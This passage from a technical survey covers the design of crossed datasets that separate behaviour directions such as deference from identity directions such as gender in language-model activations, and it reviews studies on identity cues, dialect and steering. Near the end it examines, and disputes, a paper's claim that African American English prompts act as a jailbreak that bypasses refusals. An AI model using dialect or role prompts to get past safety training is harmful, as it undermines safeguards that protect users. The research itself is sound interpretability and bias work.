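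In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing the interaction between the first two months at about layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, removing the interaction among all three months did so instead. The model did better with only that three-way interaction and the overall mean kept in the later layers than with its activations intact. The interaction between the second and third months had an equally orderly structure, but removing it made almost no difference. Control experiments suggested that this kind of structure can arise simply because the months appear together.

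A researcher therefore can't treat an interaction as noise, or assume that the model uses it because its structure is neat. She has to remove it and see what changes. Arora and colleagues chose a task whose answer depends on the combination of months, whereas most of what a model does with deference may depend very little on the speaker's gender.

### Which traits can a researcher cross?

A crossed design needs texts for every combination of behaviour and identity, so every combination has to make sense. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls two concepts causally separable if the output is well defined for every combination of their values. Changing male to female and changing English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover the four combinations. Changing English to French and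 changing English to Russian are not, because a word cannot become French and Russian at once.

Deference can be separated from gender, but mansplaining can't, because its definition includes a male speaker. A researcher could instead study condescending explanation, which women can also do. The definition of an identity can also include a behaviour. For example, lying can't be crossed with being a con artist, because a con artist must deceive people.

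A combination of concepts can be rare without being undefined. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts can still be correlated in ordinary text, and that a probe may then mix them. To avoid this, they define a direction using pairs of words that differ in only one concept, much as B uses comparisons within one gender. They also prove that adding the matching vector to the final activation makes the target concept more likely without changing the probability of any concept separable from it.

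This guarantee doesn't extend to most behaviours. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word makes it false, so pairs of words can't define truthfulness. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they also begin with different letters and name different playing cards. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering for traits such as sentiment works best in the middle layers. A researcher can use causal separability to judge whether she can fill the four cells for deference, but it doesn't guarantee that steering with B will leave gender unchanged.

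### Why right angles prove little

Angles in activation space are partly a matter of convention, although researchers sometimes take a right angle between two directions as evidence that a model keeps the concepts apart. Park and colleagues showed that one can stretch the space of final activations and compensate in the vectors for the output words, which changes the angles but leaves every output probability the same. They therefore chose a measure of angle that makes separable concepts perpendicular, and estimated it by whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors for the whole vocabulary vary equally in every direction. Under this measure, gender and translation directions in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular.

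In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) uses this fact to argue that such spaces keep concepts apart by default. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so most random pairs are within 2° of a right angle.

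*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested whether the right angles were specific to meaningful concepts. It repeated a later analysis by Park's group of nested categories in Gemma-2B, which had found that the difference between the directions for mammals and for animals was perpendicular to the direction for animals. Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same right angles, and so did a random, untrained matrix. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found the same approximate right angles in vectors built only from how often words occur together.

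Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept this objection and study the exceptions instead. They computed directions for 28 language pairs, such as English to French, in three models. Most directions that had no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the departures from right angles followed the known relationships between languages, which chance doesn't explain.

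The same reasoning applies to deference and gender. A cosine similarity of 0.01 between B and I would be unremarkable, but 0.3 would be about 19 standard deviations from zero if the directions were random in 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researcher should compare the measured cosine with those between unrelated directions in the same model. Song and Zhong describe their position and text components as nearly perpendicular, but the average cosine was about 0.05 or less in GPT-2 and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, which is well above what random directions would give.

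*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proved that an activation's scores along two perpendicular directions can still be statistically related. In the 80/20 transcripts, for example, vB and vI are exactly perpendicular, but speakers who score high for deference also tend to score high for being a woman, because most of the deferential speakers are women.

Crossing also works when the behaviour and identity directions are not perpendicular. Suppose vI is (1, 3) instead of (0, 3), and there is no interaction. B is still (2, 0), because the subtraction removes vI whatever its direction. But the overlap matters when the researcher uses B as a detector. Assertive men score 0, assertive women 2, deferential men 4 and deferential women 6, so women score 2 points higher than men who behave the same way. The researcher can correct this by scoring along (3, −1), which is perpendicular to vI. Deferring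 then adds 6 to the score and being a woman adds nothing.

### Identity that depends on the situation

The two-by-two table treats gender as a fixed label with the same meaning in every text. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) dispute this for simulated people, which companies and researchers use to test surveys and products. They define identity as a person's sense of belonging to a social category, together with the norms for how its members act. The same person can be an employee in a meeting and a parent at dinner, and may behave differently in each. Harry and Feng therefore distinguish between a person's stable attributes, such as age, the situation, and the identity that the situation brings out.

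If models represent people in this way, gender may or may not matter in a transcript labelled "woman". It might matter in an argument about maternity leave and hardly at all in a conversation about train times. The identity effect, I, would then be an average over both kinds of scenario. An interaction between deference and gender could be large where gender matters, absent elsewhere, and small on average. The researcher would have to treat the kind of scenario as a third trait and cross it with the other two. If she has already paired her texts by scenario, she can compute I and the interaction separately for each kind.

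There is better evidence that people vary like this than that models do. Harry and Feng cite a study of Reddit posts in which 72% to 74% of the variation in personality-related behaviour was within individuals, although that figure includes measurement error. They proved, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed personas can't reproduce how a particular person responds to particular situations. But in their tests this person-specific response was close to zero in every system, including the one they designed to produce it. They measured only what simulated people wrote or answered, not activations, so it is still unknown whether a model's internal direction for gender changes with the situation.

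## How are the texts written, and which confounds remain?

In a hypothetical design, a researcher crosses deference with gender. She writes 50 scenarios in which two people disagree about a decision, such as a launch date or a travel route. Each scenario appears in all four cells, one for each combination of deference and gender, and is written with four templates per cell. This gives 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 texts, 200 in each cell.

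The texts use a narrow definition of deference. A speaker defers if they hold a view, hear someone disagree, and let the other person's view decide the matter. An assertive speaker in the same position keeps their own view. The definition leaves out hedging, apology and politeness, which often accompany deference, so the texts can vary those separately.

In one scenario, a product manager wants to launch two weeks early and a test engineer objects. One template gives these four texts:

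| | Deferential | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | The test engineer, a woman, answers: "I thought testing needed two more weeks, but I'll go with your date." | The test engineer, a woman, answers: "I think testing needs two more weeks, so I'm keeping the original date." |
| Man | The test engineer, a man, answers: "I thought testing needed two more weeks, but I'll go with your date." | The test engineer, a man, answers: "I think testing needs two more weeks, so I'm keeping the original date." |

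Each reply has 13 words and no negation. The four templates signal gender in different ways:

1. A meeting transcript states the engineer's gender, as above.
2. An email gives the engineer's first name in the "From" line.
3. A passage from a novel uses a pronoun just before the reply.
4. A friend's account calls the engineer "my sister" or "my brother".

The cue always comes before the reply, because attention only carries information forward. A name at the bottom of the email could not affect the activations on the words above it.

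The researcher averages the activations over the reply tokens only. The replies are identical for women and men, so any gender difference in those activations must come from the cue, and she has to write only 100 replies, two for each scenario. Every template appears equally often in every cell, so differences between emails and novels cancel. She can compute the identity effect, I, separately for each template to see whether the cues give similar directions. She sets aside ten scenarios, with all 16 texts of each, for the held-out tests that a later section describes.

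In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) used a similar pattern to study how models treat different users. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and opened each with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional." Age, gender and nationality had two values each, so every request came in eight otherwise identical versions. The prompt also fixed the answer's format and limited it to about 120 to 150 words, so that length would not distort the counts of hedges and polite phrases. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, while Llama-3.1-70B varied more in sentiment across the groups.

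The audit varied identity and measured behaviour in the answers, so it did not cross the two. A researcher could cross them by writing a deferential and an assertive version of each request, which would give 16 cells and 480 texts.

### What each identity cue brings with it

| Cue | What else it brings in |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement | Little, but people rarely introduce themselves this way |
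| Name | Ethnicity, age and social class, and the name's frequency and number of tokens |
| Pronoun | Third-person narration, if the speaker is the one described |
| Dialect or style of speech | Grammar, vocabulary, formality and region |
| Typical interests | The topic of the text, and a stereotype about the group |

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of cue matters. They used questions about health, pay and legal rights whose correct answers do not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled identity with names, explicit labels, earlier conversations with users from the group or, for race only, African American English. In all, they gave 14.8 million prompts to three models.

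The shift for each cue is how far the answer to each prompt moved from the answer without a cue. Different lists of names gave almost the same shifts, correlating at about 0.99, even though the lists had few names in common. Shifts from names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, and shifts from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only 0.49. The type of cue affected the answers more than the group did, since shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 with the same cue, while shifts for the same group correlated at 0.66 across different types of cue.

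Even the group a model favoured depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results for race, and the same was true of gender.

Some cues to a user's identity are much weaker than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.4% of cases from an explicit label, 14.5% from dialect and at most 11.2% from a name. Cues also change the wording of the prompts, and the type of cue explained 45% of the variation in their reading level. OLMo2, another of the three models, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two. The study measured answers, not activations, but it suggests that a direction computed from two dialects could represent grammar and contain little information about race.

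Texts without an identity cue are not a neutral comparison either. Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 predicted that nearly all users were White when the prompt gave no indication of race. A researcher should therefore mark both groups in the same way, comparing "a Black engineer" with "a White engineer" rather than with "an engineer".

*Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 American first names and found that White and male names were more likely to be a single token. Models still treated the groups differently when the names had the same number of tokens, so matching token counts removes one confound but not the others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) disputes the validity and ethics of treating a name as evidence of someone's gender or race. Using many names for each group at least prevents any single name from dominating the average.

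Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each cue changes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) signals each of three demographic profiles in two ways, by dialect and by an explicit profile, so that the effect of the cue can be measured separately. The four templates in the illustration also vary the cue, on a smaller scale, but each has its own format, so a difference between them could come from either the cue or the format.

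Style of speech is an especially poor cue for gender in a study of deference. For *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives and uses of "we" than the other. Earlier research had found all of these to be more common among women. A researcher who used hedges and tag questions to signal that a speaker was a woman would be putting something close to deference into the identity cue, so crossing gender with deference would no longer separate the two.

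Van Koevering and Field also crossed the style with a man's or woman's name by adding an instruction to sign off with that name. The style affected the answers, but the name had virtually no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model represents style and gender in largely perpendicular parts of the activation space, but they inferred this from the probes and the lack of an interaction, and did not measure the angle. Accuracy for gender may also be low because they averaged activations over the whole prompt, including tokens before the name, whose activations could not contain information about it.

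### Texts that go against the association

The rare cells in this example, deferential men and assertive women, are harder to write. A language model might make an assertive woman apologise for insisting, or make a deferential man give way only as a tactic. Either text might look acceptable alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that implicit bias often appears only in the distribution of a dataset, not in single examples. The researcher should therefore read samples and also count apologies, hedges, ages and job titles in each cell.

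The model might also refuse to write some texts. This seems unlikely for deference, since neither model in the career-advice audit refused a request for any of the eight identities. Refusals are more likely when a researcher asks for texts about liars or criminals from a particular ethnic group.

Even a well-written rare text may surprise the model reading it, meaning that the model gave its words a low probability. Surprise can affect activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for surprise in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one conversation, activation along this direction rose sharply as the model worked out that a contract the user claimed to have attached was missing.

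A crossed design removes this surprise from the main effects if it is the same in both rare cells. Suppose it adds a vector s to the averages for deferential men and assertive women. With m standing for the cell averages without surprise,

B = ½[(m11 − (m01 + s)) + ((m10 + s) − m00)],

and s cancels. It also cancels from the identity effect, but the interaction changes by −2s. A large interaction might therefore only mean that the rare texts were surprising. If assertive women are more surprising than deferential men, half the difference stays in B. The researcher can check by comparing the probability the model gives to the same reply after a female cue and after a male one.

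Human readers can judge realism too. In Van Koevering and Field's study, annotators rated prompts rewritten by GPT-4 an average of 3.84 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.37 for real prompts. In a separate check, a majority of annotators judged that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts still asked for the same task as the original. For a crossed dataset, it is better to compare realism ratings between cells, because an average over the whole dataset could hide one unrealistic cell.

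Filtering can then make the cells unequal in size. Suppose a judge model keeps 95% of the texts in each common cell and 60% in each rare one, leaving 190 and 120 texts respectively. If the researcher pools them, 61% of the deferential speakers are women, compared with 39% of the assertive speakers. With the vectors from the earlier example, this imbalance turns the direction by about 19°.

Taking each cell's average first corrects the proportions, but the texts that pass the judge may still differ between cells. If the judge accepts a man as deferential only when he gives way completely, the remaining deferential men will be more deferential than the women. The data will then show an interaction between gender and deference caused by the judge's filtering.

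Filtering can leave samples of uneven size. In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), three models played 275 roles, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. The researchers computed a role's vector for full or partial role-play only if that category had at least ten responses, so some averages could rest on ten responses and others on more than a thousand. Between 377 and 463 of the 550 possible vectors remained, depending on the model. This threshold was reasonable for mapping many roles, but in a four-cell design, a cell of ten texts would contribute most of the error.

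When one version of a scenario and template fails, the researcher can discard all four. This keeps the cells equal, but at the pass rates above it would leave only about 65 of the 200 sets if failures were independent. Rewriting the failed texts keeps more data, provided the researcher records how many attempts each cell needed.

Shared replies avoid most of the problem. The judge can score a reply without seeing the speaker's gender, and each reply then passes or fails for both women and men. The dataset loses some realism, however, because women and men may defer in different words, and shared replies leave that difference out.

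### Wording, length and answer letters

Crossing leaves other differences between deferential and assertive replies, and the most obvious one, length, may not be the most important. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested a classifier on the six surface features mentioned earlier that give away correct answers in TruthfulQA, removing one feature at a time. Removing the number of negations lowered the classifier's score from 0.715 to 0.641, while removing either the word count or the rate of hedging lowered it by less than 0.01.

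Assertive replies may well contain more negations, such as "no" and "can't", so matching the replies on length alone would leave this important difference. The researcher can train a simple classifier on the number of words, negations and hedges. If it can distinguish deferential from assertive replies in new scenarios, she needs to revise the replies. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* describes two repairs for TruthfulQA. One removes pairs whose surface features reveal the answer, which left 476 of 790 pairs. The other adds 131 new pairs in which the pattern is reversed. For deference, a reversed pair might contrast the deferential "I won't argue with your date" with the assertive "The original date stands."

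Changing one feature of a text can also change others. Van Koevering and Field's rewritten prompts differed by 15 points on a formality scale, and politeness markers were 7 to 60 times denser in one style than in the other.

A stricter control uses the same reply in both versions of a scenario. An engineer says, "All right, we'll launch on the 1st." In one version she had wanted two more weeks, so she is deferring. In the other she had wanted the 1st, so she is only agreeing. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, described earlier, similarly kept the words constant. This control contrasts deference with agreement instead of assertion, so it can't replace the main dataset. But if the deference direction separates these replies too, it must represent more than wording.

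Sofroniew and colleagues tried a more general correction. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation, and removed those directions from their emotion vectors. This reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but they thought some confounds probably remained. In the deference dataset, the same method would remove a confound only if it also varied substantially in the neutral texts.

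Answer letters are a further problem in multiple-choice datasets. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets in two chat models. They randomised whether the target answer was "A" or "B" and, where relevant, "Yes" or "No". They steered the models on each question with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the target answer became more likely relative to the alternative as the coefficient increased.

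In several datasets, steering moved almost half the questions in the wrong direction. The effect often depended on the answer's format, even though the training data were balanced. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", while a vector for awareness of being a language model worked better when the target answer was "A". "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". Format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others.

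Balancing the answer letters keeps them out of the vector on average, but adding the vector can still affect one letter more than the other. Tan and colleagues concluded that simple balancing does not fix this. Researchers who steer with multiple-choice questions should therefore report results for each letter separately.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for other causes of unreliable steering. Every prompt format they tried had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. In his thesis, Braun concluded that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. In a crossed dataset, an interaction between deference and gender could also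 make the activation differences point in different directions from pair to pair.

The position of an answer can have a direction in activation space. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models as they wrote multiple-choice questions. It grouped activations from the question's opening text by the predicted position of the correct answer and took the difference in means. Adding this vector moved activations towards the chosen position. If a model writes the questions for a dataset, the researcher, not the model, should assign the answer positions.

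### Mentioned traits and other speakers' traits

A person can mention deference without deferring, as in "You always defer to him, but I'm keeping my date." If the word "defer" appears mainly in the deferential texts, the direction may partly represent the word. The templates above avoid that word. The researcher can also add texts in which assertive speakers talk about deference and check that they don't score as deferential.

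Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that someone was feeling an emotion with statements that they were not. In early layers, both kinds of statement activated the emotion's vector at the emotion word. By the late layers, activation for the negated statements had fallen almost to zero. So a deference direction taken from an early layer might respond to the topic of deference even when nobody defers.

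They also tried to build a probe for emotions that a character has but does not express. It chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new examples from the same dataset, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 38.6% when an emotional character discussed a neutral topic. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. They suspected it had learned peculiarities of the constructed dialogues. Reading the highest-scoring passages in ordinary text is an easy way to check a deference direction too. A later section discusses the related problem that a model that lies on instruction may differ from one that lies spontaneously.

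The trait may also belong to someone other than the speaker. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random. They computed a separate set of vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns, four sets in all.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vectors for the other speaker's emotions also matched across the two cases, but were nearly perpendicular to the current speaker's. The pattern remained when the labels were "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of "Human" and "Assistant". The model therefore seemed to have separate emotion vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker, rather than for users and assistants.

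Near-right angles alone are weak evidence, as the previous section explained, but chance would not produce the close matches between corresponding vectors. The study covered emotions in one model, so it is an open question whether deference works the same way. If it does, a direction computed from deferential speakers' own words might fail to detect a deferential user while the assistant is replying. Detecting the user's deference at that point would require activations from the assistant's replies, with the user's deference and the assistant's varied independently.

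### Moving away from the default Assistant

Some researchers collect texts by telling a chat model to display a trait, but this can change more than the trait. Developers train chat models to behave by default as a helpful AI assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the vectors for different roles varied mainly in how closely they resembled this default Assistant, with similar results in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the end most like the Assistant, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters were often at the end least like it.

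The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt asked them to play a harmful character. Steering away made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main axis of variation was similar, running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Opposed trait prompts could therefore move a model different distances from its default character. This inference goes beyond the paper, which did not test whether the axis contaminates directions for particular behaviours.

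Suppose a prompt for deference moves the model one unit away from the Assistant and a prompt for assertiveness moves it three units away. The difference in means, deference minus assertiveness, then contains two units pointing towards the Assistant. Crossing with gender does not remove this component if the prompts cause the same shifts for female and male characters. Adding the vector might then reduce harmful answers because it moves the model back towards the Assistant, even if deference itself has no such effect.

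The 800 texts in the illustration carry less risk because the model only reads them and isn't told to play a role. The risk rises if the researcher records activations on the model's answers to deferential and assertive users. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly predicted where the model's next response fell on the axis. Practical requests kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures moved it away. If deferential users share more worries than assertive users do, their messages could move the model further from the Assistant.

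To check for this, the researcher can collect answers to the same questions without a trait prompt, compute the Assistant Axis, and compare where the four cells fall along it. If the deferential and assertive cells differ, she can rewrite the prompts so that both sides play similar human characters, such as two test engineers, and keep only responses that stay fully in character. She could also subtract the axis from the deference vector, but if deference is part of the Assistant's character, this would also remove some of the deference.

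## What has been found about social identity and associated behaviour?

Several studies have paired a person's social identity with behaviour typical of another group, or compared different ways of signalling the same identity. None crosses a behavioural trait with a social identity and reports residual-stream activations for every combination, as the deference dataset would. But they measure what models infer about a person from typical behaviour, which affects how such a dataset should label identity.

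### Stated groups and stereotypical interests

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models keep to a user's stated identity when, for example, a man says he is a man and then asks for advice about clothing design. They covered 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. For every group except non-binary people, they collected foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that fit a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. Each conversation began with an introduction, followed by six requests built from templates.

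| Introduction | Requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No group stated | Neutral | 250 |
| No group stated | Typical of one group | 3,000 |
| Group stated | Neutral | 3,250 |
| Group stated | Typical of a different group | 7,500 |

They ran these conversations on the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. To find out which group a model associated with the user, they temporarily added text such as "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the activations. A linear probe then classified the activations as one of the groups or as "no information". They trained the probes only on introductions, which mention no foods or hobbies, so the probes could not have learned the stereotypes from their training data. As a second measure, they checked which group's name the model gave the highest probability of coming next.

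When users stated no group, their interests sometimes had a large effect on how the probe classified them. In Gemma, the probe classified 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of users with neutral interests. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation.

Stereotypes had less effect when users stated their group, but the effect did not disappear. Gemma was the most affected. For non-binary users, White users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama was affected mainly by gender stereotypes, and its probe misidentified users' gender up to 38.6% of the time.

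Little of this was visible when users asked the models directly. When users who had not stated their group asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more of it. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

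The probe results should be treated with some caution, because a probe trained on opening sentences may not work as well later in a conversation. In neutral conversations where the user had not stated an age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying the user as a child. However, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared stereotypical conversations with neutral ones of the same length, which controls for some of this drift. The second measure, which does not use the probe, also showed significant effects of stereotypes.

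### Labelling people by what they typically do

These results are a reason not to use typical behaviour to label identity in any dataset. If a researcher represents women with conversations about clothing design and men with conversations about beer, the resulting gender direction will include the whole difference in topic, and a man who likes clothing design will score as a woman.

Neplenbroek and colleagues object that the training data for an earlier set of user demographic probes make it impossible to tell how much of the direction is identity and how much is stereotype. A language model wrote the training conversations after being told which group the user belonged to, and it conveyed the group mostly through stereotypes.

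Stating the identity is better, but it leaves a problem that crossing doesn't solve. Suppose a model treats deference as a sign that the speaker is a woman. Deferring then moves every speaker's activation a fifth of the way from man to woman, whatever gender the text states. With the vectors used earlier, deferring shifts the activation by

(2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (2, 0.6).

The shift is the same for women and men, so the main effect B is also (2, 0.6), about 17° from vB. Balancing the cells can't remove the extra component, because it comes from the model's inference and not from the mix of speakers. The interaction is zero, so it doesn't reveal the extra component.

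The vector (2, 0.6) is the right answer if the researcher wants to know how deferring changes the model's activations, but it is the wrong vector to add if she wants to make a character more deferential without making the model treat the character as more female. She can check for this problem by testing whether B has a component along the identity effect, I. She would have to measure the size of the shift in her own model, because Neplenbroek and colleagues did not study deference and the effects they found varied a lot between groups and models.

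The conversations don't cover every combination of stated gender and gendered interests. A user who says he is a man may have neutral or stereotypically female interests, but never stereotypically male ones. The dataset therefore contains the rare combinations and lacks the common ones, the reverse of the usual problem. Without the common combinations, nobody can calculate the interaction between stated gender and interests. The missing conversations would be easy to add using the templates.

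Neplenbroek and colleagues also steered the models with the probes' weights. When they steered towards the stated group, its name became the most likely one in more than 77% of the conversations with clashing interests, and in all of them for many groups. When the user had stated no group and they steered towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This may be because the probe learned "no information" from introductions in which the user stated no group. Its direction may therefore represent the absence of a statement and have little to do with inferences from hobbies.

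### Does a dialect direction represent grammar or race?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) extracts a direction for dialect from paired texts. The source texts were 17,479 tweets in African American English, from accounts that earlier researchers had inferred to be African American from location and network data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English, then back into African American English as a check that the meaning had survived.

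The paper tests whether models continue a text in the dialect in which it began. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers then took steps to change this preference.

1. They took the difference in means over 7,000 pairs, African American English minus Standard American English, at the last token of each text's opening part. They scaled it to a length of 1, which gave one direction per layer.
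2. They added noise to the tokens that mark the dialect, then restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoring the activations did most to move the model towards the African American English continuation.
3. They added the direction at those four layers, with more weight on the layers that had mattered more in step 2.

Steering made the six models choose the African American English continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often after an opening in that dialect. After openings in Standard American English, the rate at which they chose the matching continuation changed by less than 3 points. Three native speakers of African American English compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation the better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and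 the unsteered one 9.8% of the time.

The direction represents something about dialect, but it could also represent the race that the model infers for the writer. Both texts in a pair come from the same tweet, so subtracting one from the other removes the topic and the writer's actual race, but not the inferred race. If a model takes "ain't doing no dishes" as a sign that the writer is Black, that inference is present on one side of the pair and weaker or absent on the other, so the difference remains in the average.

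It is uncertain how far models infer race from dialect. When asked, the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested rarely or never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, which suggests the race component could be small. But Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models' activations can contain a good deal of information about a user's group that is missing from their direct answers.

The direction may contain a third component, because people wrote the African American English side of each pair and Gemini wrote the Standard American English side. The two sides could differ in typing errors, slang and general tidiness as well as in dialect. Gemini also wrote the back-translations, so a researcher could check this by computing a second direction from the back-translations and the Standard American English texts, then seeing how closely it matches the first.

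*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that models favoured Standard American English most strongly when the text contained syntactic features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody", which is some evidence that grammar matters. But all the features come from one dialect, so a model could associate every one of them with Black speakers. The paper did not need to separate grammar from race because it aimed to make models respect the user's dialect, and it explicitly declines to use dialect as a proxy for racial identity.

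A researcher could separate dialect from race by writing each tweet in both dialects and presenting each version twice, once after an introduction that describes the writer as Black and once after one that describes the writer as White. She could then add the resulting dialect direction to a neutral text and check whether "Black" becomes more likely after "I think the race of this user is". If it does, the direction still partly represents race.

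### Dialect without a profile, and a profile without dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* uses both dialects and stated identities, but never in the same prompt. It takes 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asks Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to respond to each in one sentence. The instruction either includes a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or uses a dialect. The paper describes the design as factorial because it crosses three groups with two kinds of cue. If dialect and stated identity are treated as separate traits, however, only half of the combinations exist:

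| Dialect of the instruction | No profile | White | Black | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| African American English | yes | no | no | no |
| Singapore English | yes | no | no | no |

The data therefore can't show whether a model responds differently to African American English when the user's stated race is White, or how dialect affects its responses among users with the same stated race.

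In the paper's clearest result, Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the identity stated in the profile was "Black" than when it was "White". The prompts differ only in that word, so the race label must have caused the difference. Qwen never refused.

The paper also concludes that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safety training, because refusals almost disappeared in the dialect prompts. Its own counts make this doubtful. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were on policy grounds, and the other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The Black profile led to 630 evasions and the instruction in African American English to 116, but the plain instruction in Standard American English, with no profile, led to only 95. For African American English, the fall in refusals therefore seems to come from leaving out the profile. Only Singapore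 English, with 16 evasions, produced fewer than the plain instruction.

The profiles also state a gender and an occupation, which the dialect prompts leave out. Even a comparison of the Black profile with African American English therefore changes the dialect and the stated race, gender and occupation all at once. The paper's results all concern the models' answers, not their activations.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports another case of two cues for the same group having opposite effects. All 19 models tested rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, but gave lower hireability ratings for African American English. A researcher who averages over names and dialects to get a single direction for race may be combining cues with opposite effects.

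### What a model takes "black" to mean

An identity label may not signal an identity. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the words "black" and "white" in prompts where they could mean either race or colour. Some prompts asked a model to pair the two words with others, such as "wallet" and "revolver". The researchers compared base versions of Llama 3 with aligned versions, which have had further training to be helpful and avoid harm.

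In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced bias on one kind of prompt and increased it on another. When the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a racist association, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the aligned one. In the pairing task, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of the colour words, the aligned model's share of such answers was 38.5%.

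Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" as a colour, and tested this in the 8-billion-parameter version. They recorded the activations at "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts, inserted them into a different prompt in place of a blank word, and asked the model whether that word referred to race or colour. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers.

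| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no context | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words described as colours. The base model leaned slightly towards race in every case.

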